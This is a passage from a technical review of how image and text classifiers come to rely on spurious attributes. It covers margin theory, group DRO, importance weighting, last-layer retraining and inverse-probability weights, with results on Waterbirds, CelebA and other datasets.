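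Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the contribution of b to the output, s·w_b, is larger than the contribution of u. On new conflicting examples, these two contributions have opposite signs and the contribution of the random inputs is equally likely to be positive or negative, so accuracy is below 50%. As part of the proof, Puli and colleagues rule out classifiers that combine random inputs with a larger contribution from u by showing that these have a larger norm.

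The theorem's constants are too large for it to cover the experiment. C₂ is about 0.7, so the experiment's scale factor of 10 easily meets the third condition. But C₁ is several million in the proof, so with 100 exceptions among 1,000 examples, the theorem would require billions of inputs, and the experiment had 300. Even the rough estimate for fitting the exceptions fails there, since 4k/d is about 1.3. Gradient descent must have found a more efficient way to fit them than the one in the proof. The theorem proves that the mechanism exists, and in the experiment it also works far outside the range that the theorem covers.

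### Fewer parameters than examples

Earlier theories often attributed this kind of memorisation to classifiers with more parameters than training examples. Puli and colleagues' classifier had 300 parameters for 1,000 examples, too few to memorise 1,000 arbitrary labels. But b already gave the right answer for about 900 examples, so the classifier only had to memorise the exceptions, of which there were about 100. The number of random inputs therefore has to be large relative to the number of exceptions.

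A corollary of the theorem states that a classifier can rely on the attribute even when it has fewer parameters than examples. But with the constants from the proof, the corollary applies only if the attribute conflicts with the class in fewer than about one example in 100 million, so the experiment is better evidence.

The usual remedy for memorisation is weight decay, a penalty on the squared norm of the weights. Puli and colleagues tried it on a version of the task with 800 inputs. The best penalty raised test accuracy to only about 50%. Smaller penalties changed little, and larger ones made accuracy worse than no penalty. Puli and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on the weights favours b because b has a larger scale, so a small weight on it has a large effect.

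### Uniform margins

The maximum-margin classifier only requires every margin to be at least 1. Aligned examples can therefore have much larger margins than conflicting ones, as happens when a classifier relies on b. To prevent this, Puli and colleagues propose aiming for the same margin on every example.

In their linear task, requiring equal margins removes all reliance on b. Giving 1,000 examples the same margin imposes 1,000 equations on 300 weights. A classifier that puts all its weight on u satisfies them, since u always equals the label. Puli and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, no other weights satisfy them if there are fewer inputs than examples. With more inputs than examples, many classifiers have equal margins, and some of them use b.

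They call loss functions that favour uniform margins, including spectral decoupling, "margin control". Another of these, σ-stitch, equals ordinary cross-entropy loss until the margin m reaches a threshold, then replaces m with twice the threshold minus m. If the threshold is 1, the loss falls to 0.31 at a margin of 1, then rises to 1.31 at a margin of 3. The loss is also 1.31 at a margin of −1, so an excessively confident correct answer can have the same loss as a wrong one. Large weights on b therefore no longer easily reduce the loss on aligned examples. In the linear task, a classifier trained with σ-stitch reached perfect test accuracy within 5,000 passes through the data.

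### Results on photographs

Puli and colleagues then trained deep networks with four margin-control losses on CelebA and Waterbirds. They compared these losses with two methods that first train an ordinary network to find the examples on which b misleads it. Just Train Twice then trains a second network, giving extra weight to the examples that the first one got wrong. Correct-n-Contrast trains the second network to represent examples of the same class similarly even if they seem to differ in b. The table gives worst-group accuracy in two settings. In the first, the researchers chose the training options using bias labels in the validation data. In the second, they had only class labels and chose by average per-class accuracy.

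| | CelebA, bias labels in validation | CelebA, class labels only | Waterbirds, bias labels in validation | Waterbirds, class labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 69.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 53.3% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% | 67.8% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% | 76.7% | 75.9% | 74.5% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% | 70.3% | 80.5% | 78.7% |

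The margin-control losses have their clearest advantage when there are no bias labels. In that setting, all four losses, including the two not shown, did better than standard training and both two-stage methods on both datasets. They also take no longer to run than standard training. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the standard deviation for standard training in the first column is 9.4 points.

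Some of the gain may have come from correcting class imbalance. Both datasets have unequal classes, and a uniform margin could lead a network to fit the common class but not the rare one. Puli and colleagues therefore used separate settings for each class, but standard training had no such settings.

Standard training on CelebA was highly sensitive to learning rate and weight decay. Only two of eight combinations gave a worst-group accuracy above 60%, while every margin-control loss gave accuracies above 70% with all eight. The best standard run used a large learning rate and strong weight decay, and at its best point the losses on aligned and conflicting examples were both about 0.4. Puli and colleagues think these settings made training too unstable for the margins to grow large, and so had much the same effect as margin control.

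None of the methods came near 100% on CelebA, partly because the hair in a photograph does not always determine the label. When Puli and colleagues removed the correlation by training on groups of equal size, worst-group accuracy was still only 89%, and many of the errors were on visibly mislabelled photographs, such as one of a blond man labelled "not blond".

### Where the two accounts differ

Both accounts attribute reliance on b to the preference for small weights, but they use different criteria for failure. Nagarajan and colleagues count a positive weight on b as failure. Puli and colleagues object that a positive weight can be harmless. In a version of their task with 200 inputs, the classifier gave b some weight and still classified all test examples correctly, because u contributed more. Accuracy on conflicting examples falls below chance only if b contributes more than u, which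 their theorem establishes.

They also object that Nagarajan and colleagues do not separate the class attribute from noise. In the random features of MNIST, everything except b counts as the class attribute, including peculiarities of individual images. A small N_min can therefore mean that the classifier has memorised a few exceptions without learning much about digits.

This objection may also explain why the norm grows with the number of examples. In the linear task, a classifier can fit ten examples mostly by their random inputs, with a squared norm of roughly 10/(10 + 298) ≈ 0.03. With more examples, the random inputs become less useful for telling them apart, and the squared norm rises towards 1, the value needed to use u. Nagarajan and colleagues' premise therefore holds in Puli and colleagues' data because of the noise. The two papers describe much the same mechanism, but the later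 one shows what the classifier learns about the exceptions.

They disagree more seriously about remedies. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend weight decay against statistical skew, because it brings training to the maximum-margin classifier much sooner. That helps only if the maximum-margin classifier ignores b, and in Puli and colleagues' task it uses b. Drawing the conflicting examples more often can remove statistical skew, but geometric skew remains under any such reweighting, because the maximum-margin classifier depends on which examples are present and not on how often they occur. This matters for group weighting in deep networks. Against geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues suggest requiring larger margins on conflicting examples than on aligned ones, but this needs bias labels.

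### From linear classifiers to deep networks

In the linear theory, u and b are fixed inputs, but a deep network has to learn to extract them. There is some direct evidence that the same mechanisms still operate. Nagarajan and colleagues measured how far a network's parameters moved from their starting values during training, as a substitute for the norm. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the parameters generally moved farther when the network fit more images. Puli and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden units on 3,000 examples of their linear task, with 100 inputs. Its test accuracy stayed below 50% even after 40,000 passes, and margin-control losses raised it to 100%. In both papers, though, the tests that isolate a mechanism use an artificial non-class attribute.

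Results for regression suggest that reliance on the attribute depends heavily on the loss function and the number of parameters. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* measures reliance by replacing u with an unrelated value and checking whether the output still varies with the original label. It proves that ordinary least-squares regression does not rely on b on average if there are enough examples to determine the weights uniquely. Squared-error loss penalises outputs that are too high as well as too low, so it has the same effect as aiming for uniform margins. Penalising the norm of the weights brings the reliance back. So does adding parameters, because a model with many random features behaves like a linear model with such a penalty. Deep networks usually have more parameters than examples, so we should not expect squared error alone to prevent them from relying on b.

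*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses very wide neural networks with the neural tangent kernel. It finds that, early in training, a network learns b faster than u if the strength of b, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the strength of u. If α is the share of aligned examples, 2α − 1 is also the factor in the first gradient step on the four-point dataset. The network can therefore learn a sufficiently strong non-class attribute faster at first, even when that attribute is much less reliable than the class attribute.

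*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* analyses most of the training of a two-layer network without simplifying it to a linear one. The network sees new examples at every step, so it cannot memorise the exceptions, and any reliance on b must have another cause. Early in training, the weights on both attributes grow exponentially, but b has a large head start. Once the network uses b to classify aligned examples confidently, the gradient that would strengthen u almost disappears. Although the proof uses enough examples for the network to learn u if b were absent, accuracy tends to 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones as the number of inputs increases.

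The proof requires the share of conflicting examples, λ, to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. It also relies on a setting where b is simpler than u, since b depends on only one input and u on a combination of two. It therefore does not cover attributes that are equally simple.

If λ stays constant, the weight on b stops growing when the margin of aligned examples reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), the log-odds that b matches the label. In the four-point dataset, the limit on the weight on b is half this value. In a simplified model with a single neuron, u grows exponentially once the weight on b has stopped growing, at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples conflict and 0.09 when 1% do, so u takes roughly four times as long to overtake b at 1%. In simulations with enough conflicting examples, the full network eventually classified both groups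 perfectly. By then, some of its neurons had learned u, while others still responded mainly to b.

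## Birds and backgrounds: rare groups in large networks

The linear classifiers relied on b because it let them fit the training data with small weights. Large image networks can fit their training data just as completely, and researchers often study them on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the non-class attribute is the background. Sagawa and colleagues made it in 2019 by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forests or of oceans and lakes. The class attribute is whether the bird is a water bird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a land bird.

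| Training images | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Share of water birds | 1.6% | 85.2% | 23.2% |

The background alone predicts the class in 95% of the 4,795 training images. The odds ratio between background and class is about 359, compared with 15.4 for sex and hair colour in CelebA. Only 56 images, or 1.2%, show water birds on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, which gives more precise accuracy estimates for the rare groups. Researchers calculate average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set.

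### Results of standard training

Most papers take a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network already trained on ImageNet, and train it further on Waterbirds. Their results for standard training still differ widely. The table compares figures from Sagawa and colleagues and from Idrissi and colleagues with those in two later papers: *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022).

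| Paper | Settings | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Very strong weight decay | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | 300 passes, usual weight decay | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Kini and colleagues | 300 passes | – | 68.1% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Baseline for last-layer retraining | 98.1% | 74.9% |
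| Idrissi and colleagues | Best of 50 settings, chosen with bias labels | – | 85.5% |

Using bias labels to choose the settings does not fully explain the last figure, because Sagawa and colleagues also did this in one experiment and reached only 63.7%. Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings, and their best run used batches of four images, whereas Sagawa and colleagues always used batches of 128. Because baselines differ this much between papers, a method's gain over a baseline is most informative when both results come from the same paper.

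### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Standard training minimises the average loss over all training images, which the 56 water birds on land have little effect on. Sagawa and colleagues instead use group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss. It needs a bias label for every training image, but none when the network is in use.

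The algorithm keeps a weight q for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on the example and multiply the group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, multiplied by its group's weight.

Suppose four groups start with weights of 0.25, η is 0.1, and the loss stays at 2 for one difficult group and 0.1 for the others. After ten draws from each group, the difficult group has a weight of 0.69 and the others about 0.10 each. As the network improves on the difficult group, that group's weight stops growing relative to the rest.

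The table gives worst-group accuracy in three training regimes. Early stopping meant one pass through the data for the image networks and three passes for the language model.

| | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, usual settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
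| CelebA, strong weight decay | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, usual settings | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, both methods correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group. If the loss is close to zero in every group, the highest group loss is too, so group DRO has almost nothing left to correct, and the errors appear only on new images.

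Strong weight decay and early stopping prevent such a close fit, so the network gets some training examples wrong. Standard training and group DRO distribute these errors differently across groups. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, standard training classified 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, while group DRO classified 97.5% correctly. Weight decay also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of that difference carried over to new images.

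Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO needs strong regularisation, meaning weight decay or early stopping. Their conclusion fits the results on CelebA and MultiNLI better than those on Waterbirds, where group DRO gained 17 points with the usual settings and strong regularisation added another 8 or 9.

Small groups still generalise worse than large ones. In the Waterbirds network with strong weight decay, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for water birds on land and 0.03 for land birds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

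Group DRO can work even when its training groups do not exactly match the groups used to evaluate it. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced the attribute for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups.

A simpler method than group DRO samples every group equally often throughout training. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods, equal sampling reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, lower than standard training. Weighting groups equally does not produce equal losses if some groups are harder to learn. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, some set of fixed weights always gives the same solution as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample showing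 that this can fail for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks.

### Why weights lose their effect

Fixed weights can also lose their effect in networks that fit all their training data. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as another changed a network's predictions early in training, but that after enough training, most weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

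*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple explanation for linear classifiers. Giving an example a weight of 3 has the same effect on the loss as including it three times, and repeating examples does not change the maximum-margin classifier that training approaches. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that the weights do not affect this limit and extends the result to some nonlinear networks.

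The effect of weighting fades slowly, as a calculation with two examples shows. Suppose their inputs have nothing in common, so that training on one does not affect the other. For exponential loss, an example with weight w has a margin of ln(1 + wt) after training time t. Let one example have a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 62.5, the size ratio between the largest and smallest groups in Waterbirds. The heavier example's margin is 1.6 times as large as the other's at t = 1,000 and 1.3 times as large at t = 1,000,000. The ratio continues to fall towards 1 because the extra weight adds at most ln 62.5 ≈ 4.1 to the margin, while both margins keep growing.

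Importance weights continue to matter if the classifier cannot fit every example. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) confirms this for a linear classifier on overlapping classes. In its experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs, the weights affected deep networks early in training. They also had a clear effect when combined with weight decay, but not with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The 2018 paper notes that the influence of the weights then depends on the strength of the weight decay, which is awkward because the two have no obvious connection.

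Stopping early avoids the problem, and Idrissi and colleagues note that it also makes equal sampling resemble subsetting. One pass through CelebA with equal sampling from the four groups makes about 40,700 draws from the 71,629 non-blond women. Because some women are drawn more than once, the network trains on only about 43% of them, but it trains on practically every blond man many times.

### Changing the loss

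Wang and colleagues blame the exponential tail of cross-entropy loss. They propose a loss that falls more slowly at large margins, such as 1/m, where m is the margin. With this loss, the ratio of the margins in the two-example calculation tends to the cube root of the ratio of the weights. A weight of 62.5 therefore gives a margin about 4 times as large, however long training continues.

They prove a related result for class imbalance. If one class has τ times as many examples as the other, weighting the rare class by about τ³ lets the test error fall to zero as the problem grows, provided the classes are far enough apart. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error rate of at least 12.5% under severe imbalance.

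To test the new loss on a correlation, they trained networks on 2% of CelebA, which included 33 blond men. They kept training after the networks classified every training image correctly. Group weights made little difference with cross-entropy but raised accuracy with the new loss, and squaring the weights raised it further. Early stopping improved results with both losses, and the new loss then had no clear advantage over cross-entropy on CelebA.

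Kini and colleagues change the margins directly. Their loss for an example with margin m is

ln(1 + e^(ι − Δm))

where ι and Δ depend on the group. A smaller Δ means that the example needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. For water birds on land they set Δ to (56/3,498)^0.3 ≈ 0.29, so these images need margins about 3.5 times as large as those of the biggest group. At the start of training, however, a small Δ also reduces the influence of the rare group. A suitable ι can offset this, but it has no effect on the solution that a linear classifier eventually reaches.

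After 300 passes through Waterbirds, this loss raised worst-group accuracy from 68.1% to 76.7%, and to 78.9% when combined with group DRO. Group DRO with ordinary cross-entropy reached 75.2%. All these figures are below the 86.0% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained in 2019 with group DRO and a single pass. Changing the loss makes weights useful in fully trained networks, but stopping early seems to help more on this dataset.

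### Larger models and rare groups

A smaller model also fits its training data less closely. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size while weighting each group by the inverse of its frequency. On CelebA, they used 10-layer networks, the widest with layers 96 times as wide as the narrowest. The narrowest network had the highest worst-group accuracy, 74.4%. Networks wide enough to fit every training image fell below 40%, although their average accuracy was higher.

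With group weights, the best model on Waterbirds reached 73.4% worst-group accuracy, while models that fitted all the training data reached at most 57.6%. The Waterbirds models were linear classifiers on random combinations of the outputs of a fixed ResNet-18, so only the CelebA experiment varied the size of a network that learned its own features. Without group weights, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size on both datasets.

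Experiments with synthetic data link the effect to the correlation. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on the rare groups when 90% of the examples were bias-aligned, but better when all groups were the same size or when the researchers replaced b with noise.

The proposed explanation is that large models tend towards solutions that require little memorisation. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 training examples are bias-conflicting, and that noise in u makes it indicate the wrong class in 160. A large model then tends to use b, because that leaves it 50 examples to memorise instead of 160. A small model can memorise neither set, and the group weights make errors on the conflicting examples add heavily to the loss, so it uses u. Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, building on the maximum-margin account. They assume that u is noisier than b, and acknowledge that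 this need not hold in real data.

Model size matters less under strong weight decay. In that setting, larger weighted models did better on Waterbirds, though a small network was still best on CelebA.

### Discarding data instead of weighting it

If all groups are the same size, using b no longer reduces how much a model must memorise. The researchers therefore cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 224 images of Waterbirds. Larger models then did better on average and on the worst group. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced data reached 84.9% on its worst group, about 10 points above the best small network with group weights. The two networks had almost the same average accuracy, at 88.9% and 88.7% respectively.

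Unlike weighting, discarding examples changes which ones the network has to fit. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that group subsetting can improve a maximum-margin classifier when the inputs have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common.

Idrissi and colleagues compared group balancing with more elaborate methods. Group upsampling and group subsetting apply the class-balancing methods to groups. The table gives worst-group accuracies. Just Train Twice is the only method in it that trains without bias labels.

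| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group upsampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group subsetting | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

On three of the datasets, the first three methods differ by no more than the variation between runs. Group subsetting was about seven times as fast as group DRO. When the researchers considered only runs with weak weight decay and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsetting, 12 for upsampling and 10.3 for group DRO. One would expect this if weighting examples loses its effect in networks that fit all the training data.

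MultiNLI is the exception. Only 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so the correlation helps a network classify only a few of them. Group subsetting still discards more than 95% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing this data hurts more than removing the correlation helps, and that group DRO can correct a mild correlation more flexibly.

All of these methods used bias labels in the validation data to choose settings. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.4 points for group subsetting and 14.9 points for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that bias labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

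### Retraining only the last layer

The methods described so far retrain the whole network. Last-layer retraining, which Hill and colleagues later analysed, replaces only the final layer and keeps the others from standard training. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the new layer on a small set of held-out images with groups of equal size, which takes little time because the layer is a linear classifier.

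| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The comparison with group DRO is somewhat uneven because retraining used the validation images to fit the new layer, while group DRO used them only to choose settings. The Waterbirds validation set has about 1,200 images, so it should contain roughly 140 water birds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. But retraining needs no bias labels for the training images.

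A new last layer can only combine features the network already has, so the network must have represented the bird well, and its original last layer must have given the bird too little weight. Yang and colleagues' benchmark also suggested this, and Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed it by showing networks the same birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained with three strengths of correlation.

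| Bias-aligned share in training | Original backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Once the misleading background was removed, even a network trained without any images of water birds on land could recognise birds almost as well as one trained on balanced data. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, but Kirichenko and colleagues also found useful features in networks that had not been pretrained. They trained these on images that each joined a digit and an object, like those of Shah and colleagues, with the digit as the non-class attribute. When the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could classify the objects almost as accurately as a network trained on the objects alone.

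*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) extends the comparison to networks trained with group DRO. Across several datasets, standard training produced features about as useful as those from group DRO, which suggests that group DRO also works mainly by changing how the last layer combines features.

### When retraining the last layer is not enough

A network does not always learn features of the class attribute u that a new last layer can use. In the experiments with joined images, retraining the last layer did not fully recover u when the objects were cars and trucks and the digits matched the class in every training image. The objects were much harder to learn than the digits, and the network could classify every training image from the digits alone.

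The theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022) adds a second condition, that u must predict the label with much less noise than b does. If u is noisier, standard training can make the network's features worse, so that a new last layer does better on the features from before training than on those from after it. Waterbirds is the favourable case, because the bird determines the label and the background is wrong 5% of the time.

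Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data. They found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but that the retrained networks remain susceptible to the correlation. *Complexity Matters* (2024) attributes the success of retraining to reduced use of a part of the network that responds to b, and finds that this part persists when the correlation is strong, which may explain why the networks remain susceptible.

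### Networks trained on ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet itself, which has no deliberately added correlation. They sorted some of its photographs into nine broad classes and fitted a new last layer on the ordinary images. The resulting classifier correctly identified 92% of objects shown against black, but only 86% of objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Fitting the layer on images with random backgrounds instead improved accuracy on both kinds of test image, but slightly lowered it on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful clue. A vision transformer, a different type of network, gave similar results. These tests date from 2022 and cover only image classifiers. Models trained on pictures and captions together learn from different data, so their reliance on backgrounds needs to be measured separately.

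Retraining the last layer did less to reduce reliance on texture. On images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose the shape's class 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the same images raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer and to 60.3% with the whole network trained. Most of the difference between the two methods must come from the features, which retraining the last layer leaves unchanged.

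## Weighting out the correlation: a test on four image datasets

The group weights in the Waterbirds experiments either made the groups equal or followed their losses. Do and colleagues derive a weight from their factorisation of the average training loss:

L = Σ p(b) p(u|b) ℓ(u, b)

Multiplying the loss on each example by its inverse-probability weight, 1/p(u|b), cancels the correlation and leaves Σ p(b) ℓ(u, b).

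### What each weight leaves behind

In the remaining sum, every class has the same coefficient, p(b), for a given value of b. The weighted classes are therefore equally frequent within each colour or sex. *Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects* (2026) proves the equivalent result for a binary treatment. After weighting, a person's probability of treatment is one half, whatever their other characteristics.

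The weight 1/p(u|b) corrects class imbalance as well as the correlation, although Do and colleagues set out to correct only the latter. Two related weights keep the original class frequencies. The weight p(u)/p(u|b) leaves Σ p(u) p(b) ℓ(u, b), which makes u and b independent and keeps the frequencies of both. The weight 1/p(b|u), which comes from factorising the joint distribution as p(u) p(b|u), leaves Σ p(u) ℓ(u, b), where the values of b are equally frequent within each class.

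Suppose that in a collection of 1,000 photographs, 180 of the 600 women and 20 of the 400 men are blond. The table gives each group's share of the total weight when hair colour is the class.

| | Unweighted | 1 / p(hair given sex) | p(hair) / p(hair given sex) | 1 / p(sex given hair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 18% | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Non-blond women | 42% | 30% | 48% | 40% |
| Blond men | 2% | 20% | 8% | 10% |
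| Non-blond men | 38% | 20% | 32% | 40% |
| All blond people | 20% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| All women | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |

Under all three weights, the same share of women and men are blond. Each blond man has a weight of 20 under the first, 4 under the second and 10 under the third. A fourth weight, one over the frequency of the group, would give each group 25% of the total weight.

The choice of weight matters only when the classes or the values of b have unequal frequencies. In three of Do and colleagues' four datasets, the classes are about equally frequent and so are the values of b. All four weights are therefore proportional to one another, and the experiments cannot show which is best. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) weights by 1/p(b|u), so that every group within a class contributes equally to the loss. Do and colleagues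 also considered this weight but found it hard to estimate without bias labels. They tried a generative model that represents each class as a cloud of points, with unusual images far from the centre. The cloud's density is not a probability, and it becomes extremely small when the points have many coordinates, so its inverse is not a usable weight.

### The causal reading

Inverse-probability weights come from research on treatment effects. If doctors prescribe a drug mostly to older patients, and age also affects recovery, then age is a confounder. Researchers can weight each patient by one over the probability, given age, of the treatment that patient received. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (2024) describes the result as a pseudo-population in which treatment and confounder are independent, much as in a randomised trial.

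In Do and colleagues' version, the class attribute u is the treatment, the non-class attribute b is the confounder, and the label y is the outcome. They write p(y|do(u)) for the probability of a label if someone set the class attribute to u without changing b. Under the assumptions below,

p(y|do(u)) = Σ p(b) p(y|u, b) = Σ p(u, b) p(y|u, b)/p(u|b)

The two sums are equal because p(u, b) = p(b)p(u|b), but only if u is fixed and the sums run over b alone. Do and colleagues write the second sum as an average over both u and b, which would add up the results for all classes. If shape determines the digit, that total is 1 for every label, so it doesn't measure the effect of a particular shape. The standard formula, given in *Methodological Foundations of Modern Causal Inference in Social Science Research* (2024), avoids the problem with an indicator that is 1 for the chosen treatment and 0 for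 all others.

The connection with the weighted loss is an inequality. Minus the logarithm of an average is never larger than the average of minus the logarithms, so

−log Σ p(b) p(y|u, b) ≤ −Σ p(b) log p(y|u, b)

The left side is the loss on the interventional prediction. The right side is the ordinary loss averaged over values of b drawn independently of u. The two are equal if the classifier makes the same prediction for every value of b, as an unbiased classifier should. Do and colleagues conclude that their weighted loss is an upper bound on the interventional loss.

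That is correct, but the bound is looser than necessary. Averaging the right side over the training examples multiplies each class's term by its frequency p(u), which gives the loss with weights p(u)/p(u|b). Weights of 1/p(u|b) omit the factor p(u) and can only make the loss larger. With ten equally frequent digits, the loss is ten times as large, but the same classifier minimises it. When the classes are not equally frequent and the classifier cannot fit every example, minimising the two losses leads to different compromises.

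The causal reading assumes that b includes every confounder. Weights based on colour would not remove a second correlation, for example between the digit and the thickness of the line. The causal reading also assumes that every combination of u and b occurs. If the training data contain no green 7, no weight can make up for its absence.

When shape determines the label, a classifier that uses only shape minimises the unweighted loss as well as the weighted one, so the bound does not explain why weighting helps, even if both assumptions hold. The weights must therefore help by changing the course of training. In the four-point dataset, for example, they make aligned and conflicting examples count equally, so the first gradient step no longer strengthens b.

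### Estimating the weights without bias labels

If the data have bias labels, p(u|b) can be calculated by counting. If not, Do and colleagues train a second classifier that is meant to use only b. Like Nam and colleagues, they train it with generalised cross-entropy, which strengthens whatever the network learns first. If the classifier has learned only colour, the probability it assigns to an image's label estimates p(y|b), which they use in place of p(u|b).

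The weight for an image x with label y is

w = min(1/q(y|x), γ)

where q is the biased classifier's probability and γ is a maximum, or clamp. Without the clamp, an image to which the biased classifier gives a probability of one in a million would count a million times. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) describes the same trade-off for its own weights: avoiding very small probabilities reduces the variance of the estimate but makes it less accurate.

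Do and colleagues then rescale the weights so that the largest is 10. With γ = 200, a typical aligned image has a weight of about 0.05, so the network makes only tiny updates on most of its training data and learns slowly. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, they therefore start with equal weights for all images and gradually move to the final weights, which they call annealing.

### Results on four datasets

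The tests used Colored MNIST with coloured backgrounds, Corrupted CIFAR-10 with fairly mild corruption, and two sets of photographs, Biased CelebA and BAR. Biased CelebA is a selection from CelebA in which most blond people are women and most others are men. In its most biased version, each class has about 20,000 photographs, 100 of them bias-conflicting. BAR, which has no bias labels, contains photographs of six actions, each usually shown in a typical place, such as climbing on a rocky mountain.

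The table gives test accuracy. The three middle methods work without bias labels. PGD, by Ahn, Kim and Yun, also starts with a biased classifier but samples each image in proportion to the size of its gradient in that classifier's last layer. The last column gives results for weights calculated from the bias labels.

| Dataset, bias-conflicting share | Standard training | Learning from Failure | PGD | Estimated weights | Weights from bias labels |
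|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 80.2% | 93.4% | 96.2% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 87.5% | 94.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| Colored MNIST, 5% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 28.0% | 42.0% | 44.9% | 45.8% | 36.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | 34.6% | 53.4% | 47.4% | 51.6% | 46.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 59.3% | 70.0% | 63.6% | 70.5% | 70.3% |
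| Biased CelebA, 0.5% | 77.4% | 77.8% | 78.1% | 87.5% | 86.5% |
| Biased CelebA, 1% | 80.6% | 85.5% | 79.3% | 86.4% | 85.3% |
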